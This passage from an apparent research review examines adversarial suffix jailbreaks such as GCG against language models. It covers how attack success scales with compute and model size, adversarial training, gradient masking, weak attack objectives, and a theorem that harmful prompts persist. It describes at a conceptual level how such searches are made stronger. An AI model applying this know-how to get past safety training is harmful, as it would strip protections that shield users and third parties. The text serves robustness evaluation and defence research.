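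Random sampling can test whether working suffixes are rare, but it can't show that none exist. If a share $p$ of all suffixes works, the chance that $N$ random suffixes all fail is $(1-p)^N$. This chance drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/N$, so after $N$ failures a researcher can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about $3/N$. A full GCG run tests 256,000 suffixes. If the same number of random suffixes all failed, the researcher could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 85,000 suffixes works, but this would still allow for $10^{85}$ working suffixes.

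On some models, working suffixes aren't especially rare. In Ciosek and colleagues' control, random suffixes succeeded on 8.1% of requests to Llama 2 without any search, although the model may have answered some of those requests even with no suffix. *SALSA* (2026) describes a way to learn a distribution of adversarial suffixes and sample varied ones that work across many requests and models. Working suffixes therefore aren't isolated cases, though they could still be a tiny share of all suffixes.

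A successful attack puts an upper limit on the effort needed to find an adversarial prompt. We can't infer a minimum from a failed attack, because another method might succeed with less effort.

### What the same search costs on different models

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured attacks by the number of arithmetic operations they needed to succeed on half of the requests. Their most useful comparison uses Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released versions from four stages of training. All four have 8 billion parameters, so a GCG step takes about the same amount of computation on each. The template attack in the last column puts the request into ready-made wordings and doesn't optimize any tokens.

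| Tulu 3 version | Trillions of operations for GCG to reach 50% | GCG success in 10 steps | Template success in 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 59 | 100% | 100% |
| After training on example replies | not reached | 31% | 50% |
| After training on preferred replies | 521 | 52% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 504 | 54% | 90% |

Chat training made the same search take at least eight times as much compute. The model's size and architecture didn't change, so the difference must come from what the model learned.

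However, these GCG runs lasted only ten steps. At 128 tests per step, each run tested 1,280 suffixes, about 0.5% of the original number. The results show that training can delay an attack, but not how many requests the model would still refuse after a full run.

Other attacks also found working prompts that GCG missed. On Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, GCG succeeded on 36% of requests, while an attack that uses a second language model to rewrite the request succeeded on 98%. Working prompts therefore existed for most of the requests on which GCG failed. Some of those requests may still have had no working suffix, because the rewriting attack could change the whole request, while GCG could only add a suffix.

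A version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training was more robust to rewriting, whose success rate fell to 75%, but less robust to GCG, whose success rate rose to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training had covered adversarial prompts in ordinary language, which GCG's token sequences don't resemble.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training attacks a model while it is learning and teaches it to respond safely to the attacks. The first attempts with language models, in 2023, had little effect. Zephyr R2D2, which was trained on GCG suffixes, was the first clear improvement, but each suffix took 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes to compute.

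Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the suffixes with small changes to the embeddings of the request. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $y$ a refusal and $\hat{y}$ a harmful reply. For each request, the method takes ten gradient steps to find a perturbation $\delta$ that makes $\hat{y}$ more probable. It then changes the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce

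$$
-\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta),
$$

which makes the refusal more probable and the harmful reply less probable under that perturbation. A further term, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

Because gradients are accurate for such small steps, ten forward and ten backward passes are enough for each attack. In total, training took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2's.

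The resulting robustness carried over to token attacks. After Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, GCG and two attacks that write more natural prompts generally succeeded less often on them. On one version of Phi-3-mini, all three attacks failed on all 40 test requests. Training a Gemma model the same way but without perturbations produced no gain.

This result is surprising because the perturbations were only 5% to 10% as long as an average embedding. Swapping between two embeddings of equal length at right angles covers 141% of that length, at least 14 times as far as the perturbations. The training therefore didn't simply cover the neighbouring tokens, and may instead have made the model less willing to comply with harmful requests in general.

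Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a standard test would give for only four data points, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

Later experiments confirm that the training works against GCG but also show its limits. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attacked versions of Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. One version was trained only on embedding perturbations. Another was trained with *MixAT* (2025), which combines such perturbations with token attacks. A third was trained with the paper's own method, which applies embedding perturbations to a much wider range of prompts.

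| Training | GCG | Random variations of the request | Prompts sampled from a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None against attacks | 39% | 99% | 98% |
| Embedding perturbations | 4% | 0% | 88% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% |
| Perturbations of varied prompts | 8% | 0% | 32% |

The drop from 99% to 0% for random variations is the best evidence of real robustness here. The random-variation attack doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients can't explain its failure.

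For the attack in the last column, the researchers started with a harmful reply and used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position, to write prompts likely to lead to it. This attack needed no gradient search, yet it succeeded on 88% of requests to the model trained on embedding perturbations, so prompts that elicit harmful replies still existed for most requests. The training had protected the model against prompts close to familiar requests, but not against the many other ways of asking.

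Xhonneux and colleagues had noticed a simple version of this problem. Their models and R2D2 tended to refuse requests phrased as commands, the usual form in the training data, but answer the same requests when they were phrased as polite questions. R2D2 even refused a command to tell a story.

Training on more varied prompts made the models harder to attack. At least one of the attacks that Hu and colleagues tried still succeeded for 36% of requests to Llama 3 8B and 18% of requests to Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 100% for the original models. But Llama's score on a test of harmless questions that sound harmful fell from 66% to 46%, so some of the resistance may come from refusing more often in general.

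The training may also teach too narrow a response. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that if a model always opens with a refusal, it looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, even if it hasn't learned to correct itself after starting a harmful reply.

### Are larger models harder to attack?

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on three open models. GPT-4o judged the attack successful on 62.6% of requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% to Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% to GPT-OSS-20B. The last number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. The researchers suggest that larger models have more complicated loss landscapes, in which the search gets stuck.

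They didn't measure the landscapes, though, and the models differ in more than size, since three developers built them with different training data and safety training. The search was also small, with 200 steps of 100 tests each, about 8% of the tests in an original GCG run. The success rate also varied with the type of request, rising to 12.3% on GPT-OSS-20B for harmful coding requests.

If larger models mainly trap the search in local optima, a method that can leave them should help. Tan and colleagues tried simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate and does so less often as the search progresses. Their version samples tokens for the shortlist with probabilities based on the gradient, then chooses among the tested suffixes with probabilities proportional to

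$$
e^{-\Delta\ell/T},
$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is how far a suffix's loss is above the lowest loss in that step. The temperature $T$ was 0.5% of the current loss in the better of two settings. At a loss of 2, $T$ is 0.01, and a suffix that is 0.02 worse than the best is chosen about 14% as often.

The researchers tested annealing only on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would help on the 20-billion-parameter model, where the explanation about local optima matters most. On the Llama model, annealing raised the success rate from 68.7% to 73.6% when they counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but made little difference when GPT-4o judged the replies. Doubling the temperature lowered both rates.

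Comparisons within a single model family are more informative. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into text classifiers and attacked them with GCG. On film reviews, the attack's success rate fell from almost 100% on the smallest model to below 20% on the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, model size made no apparent difference.

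GCG's success in getting Qwen2.5 chat models to answer harmful questions fell steadily as the models got larger. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, because in their other experiments larger models learned more from each adversarial example. Size may therefore help mainly by making safety training more effective.

Five rounds of adversarial training on GCG suffixes reduced the attack success rate against the classifiers from over 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5%. The training also protected against suffixes from another attack, but not reliably against adversarial tokens placed before the text.

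The researchers also asked how much computation an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. If $D$ is the computation spent on training and $A$ the computation needed for the attack, the results roughly follow

$$
A \propto D^{s}, \qquad s < 1 .
$$

With $s = 0.5$, for example, doubling the training would force the attacker to use only 41% more computation. The attacker had this advantage at every model size in the study. But attacking larger models took more computation for the same amount of training, so the defender could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

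That would support the claim that harmful prompts can come to require too much computation to find, but not that they disappear. GCG's success kept rising smoothly with computation, even against the adversarially trained classifiers. The forecast also depends on attackers not finding a more efficient search.

### Inputs that no text can produce

Attacks with free vectors succeed on nearly every open model, but text may be unable to produce those vectors, so the attacks' success isn't evidence against robustness to token changes. Resistance to free vectors would be much stronger evidence for robustness. Every token sequence is also a sequence of vectors, so a model that resisted all possible vectors would resist all prompts. Embedding-based training doesn't come close to guaranteeing this, because it only trains the model to resist the perturbations that a few gradient steps find around a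 limited set of requests.

### Hidden weaknesses and misleading gradients

Research on image classifiers gives a reason to be cautious about robustness measured with gradients. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on making gradients uninformative, an effect known as gradient masking. Adversarial images still existed for these seven, and attacks designed to get around the masking defeated six of them completely and the other partly.

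A classifier that rounds every pixel to one of a few levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value. A larger change can still fool the classifier. Safety training could similarly make a language model's loss rougher around harmful requests without removing the adversarial prompts that work.

Developers can even do this deliberately. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that fine-tunes a model so that suffix searches end in deceptive local minima or produce suffixes the defender can trace. This may stop many attacks, but an attacker who finds a suffix another way can avoid these minima.

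Gradient-free search is a useful test for masking. If it succeeds where a gradient attack with the same budget fails, the gradient was misleading. If both fail, the result is less clear, because a rough loss landscape also makes gradient-free search harder.

On this test, adversarial training looks better than the masked image defences did. Random variations failed completely against the Llama model trained on embedding perturbations. Howe and colleagues also found that classifiers trained against GCG resisted BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time without gradients. BEAST is weaker than GCG, so its failure doesn't rule out masking. Random search did break R2D2, but mainly because the attack changed the form of the prompt.

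Both kinds of search may be too weak to test a defence properly. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain and colleagues found that simple defences, such as filtering out improbable text, held up fairly well, but they couldn't tell whether the defences were strong or the text optimizers were weak and needed a lot of computation. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that the lack of strong automated attacks still makes defences for language models hard to evaluate. Ehghaghi and colleagues recount that Nasr and colleagues later got past most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had reported almost no successful attacks.

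### The case of diffusion language models

*Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) shows how hard these explanations can be to separate. It adapts GCG to find suffixes that make models answer trivia questions incorrectly, and compares two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, with ordinary models of similar size. A diffusion language model starts with a fully masked reply and fills it in over many steps, rather than writing from left to right.

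| Model | Type | Largest drop in accuracy | Average gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | −0.02 (a slight gain) | 2,100 |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 0.44 | 427 |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 0.05 | 1,472 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 0.25 | 1,627 |

The attack barely affected the diffusion models, even though their gradients weren't small. Yadav and colleagues observed that the loss rose steadily during attacks on the ordinary models but jumped up and down on the diffusion models. They concluded that the diffusion models' gradients point in inconsistent directions and that the loss surface is too jagged for the search.

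A simpler explanation is that the loss estimates were noisy. A diffusion model's loss is an average over many random choices of which answer tokens to mask, but the attack used only one random choice for each gradient. For each choice, the loss is the sum of the errors on the masked tokens. If each token in a ten-token answer contributes 2, masking one token gives a loss of 2 and masking nine gives 18, even with the same suffix. The measured loss would therefore fluctuate even if the true loss varied smoothly.

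Athalye and colleagues had the same problem with image defences that used random changes, and solved it by averaging gradients over many random draws. For a diffusion model, averaging over 100 independent masks would reduce the gradient noise about tenfold. The attack would also have to compare candidate suffixes on the same masks, because otherwise a suffix might score better only because its masks were easier.

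The test was also short, with suffixes of four or eight tokens and only 50 steps. The choice of questions may have made the diffusion models look more robust. Without an attack, LLaDA answered only 18.5% of trivia questions correctly in the study's main test. If the drops are in percentage points, its accuracy couldn't have fallen by the 20 points that the researchers required for a successful attack, and Dream, which scored 22%, would have had to get almost every question wrong.

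The models therefore probably look robust because the attack is weak. The experiment doesn't prove this, because nobody has shown that effective short suffixes exist for these questions. Yadav and colleagues limit their claim to short gradient-based suffix attacks. They also cite an attack designed for diffusion models that jailbreaks them almost every time, so the models aren't robust to harmful prompts in general.

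### When the attacker optimizes the wrong thing

An attack may fail because its objective was poor, even if the search worked well and the model is not robust.

Suppose one suffix makes a model comply 60% of the time, but in its own words, so the standard opening "Sure, here is" has a probability of only 0.001 and the target loss is 6.9. Another suffix raises the probability of that opening to 0.2, for a loss of 1.6, but the model always refuses after writing it. The attack selects the second suffix because its loss is lower, even though it is useless, and a better optimizer would do the same.

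Ben-Tov and Sharif tested on Gemma 3 12B how much the choice of target matters. They optimized suffixes for 15 harmful requests from three random starts, then measured how well each suffix worked on 100 other requests. Each variant changed only one part of the attack and kept the same search method. Replacing the standard opening with the reply of a version of Gemma that no longer refused raised median success to more than 1.5 times its original level. Using that version's output probabilities as the target had a similar effect.

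The new target was probably easier to reach because it was closer to what the model would write if it complied. Using different loss functions for the same opening brought no consistent gain, and neither did adding extra terms, such as one that steers the model's internal vectors away from refusal. The wording of the target limited the attack more than the loss function did.

The comparison covers one model, and it measures how well suffixes transfer to new requests rather than how often an attack succeeds on the request it was built for. It still suggests that some earlier attacks failed for reasons other than the lack of a working prompt. The problem may be worse for models that reason before answering, such as GPT-OSS-20B, which may not naturally begin with a standard opening even when it complies.

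The final loss can help identify why an attack failed. If the loss is low but the model still refuses, the objective was wrong. This may have happened in the exponentiated gradient attacks on Llama 2, where the loss fell nearly to zero but most attacks failed. If the loss stays high, the cause could be a weak search, a robust model or a target the model would never write.

### A proof that harmful prompts exist

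There is also a theoretical argument against the claim that a model can have no harmful prompts at all. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, published in 2023, Wolf and colleagues treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

$$
P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+ .
$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part $P_-$, and safety training may have made it very small. A prompt changes the weights. Text that is more typical of $P_-$ than of $P_+$ makes the model behave more like $P_-$, just as evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. After a prompt $s$, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the bad part is

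$$
\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \log\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)} .
$$

Now build the prompt from sentences drawn from $P_-$, and suppose that each one raises this number by at least $\beta$ on average. To leave the good part with a weight of only $\eta$, the prompt needs about

$$
n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)
$$

sentences. If the bad part starts with a weight of one in a million and each sentence adds 2, ten sentences are enough to raise its weight to 99%. If training makes the bad part another million times rarer, the attacker needs only seven more sentences. Under these assumptions, reducing a behaviour without removing it completely always leaves prompts that bring it back.

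The proof requires that the bad part has some weight to begin with and continues to behave badly whatever the prompt. The two parts must also remain distinguishable, so that each new sentence adds evidence, and the amount of evidence must not vary too much from one prompt to another. Finally, the prompt must be allowed to be as long as necessary.

Nobody has shown that a real chat model meets all these conditions. A language model gives every possible reply a probability above zero, so harmful text is never impossible, but this doesn't mean that the model contains a part that behaves badly after every prompt. If training taught a model to recover whenever a text turned harmful, long passages of bad behaviour might not make further bad behaviour more likely, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

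Some real attacks resemble the construction in the proof. Howe and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour jailbroke leading models of the time, and the attack became more successful as the prompt grew. This supports the idea that evidence accumulates over a long prompt. But the theorem doesn't imply that a 20-token suffix exists for every request, or that a search could find one with a reasonable amount of compute.
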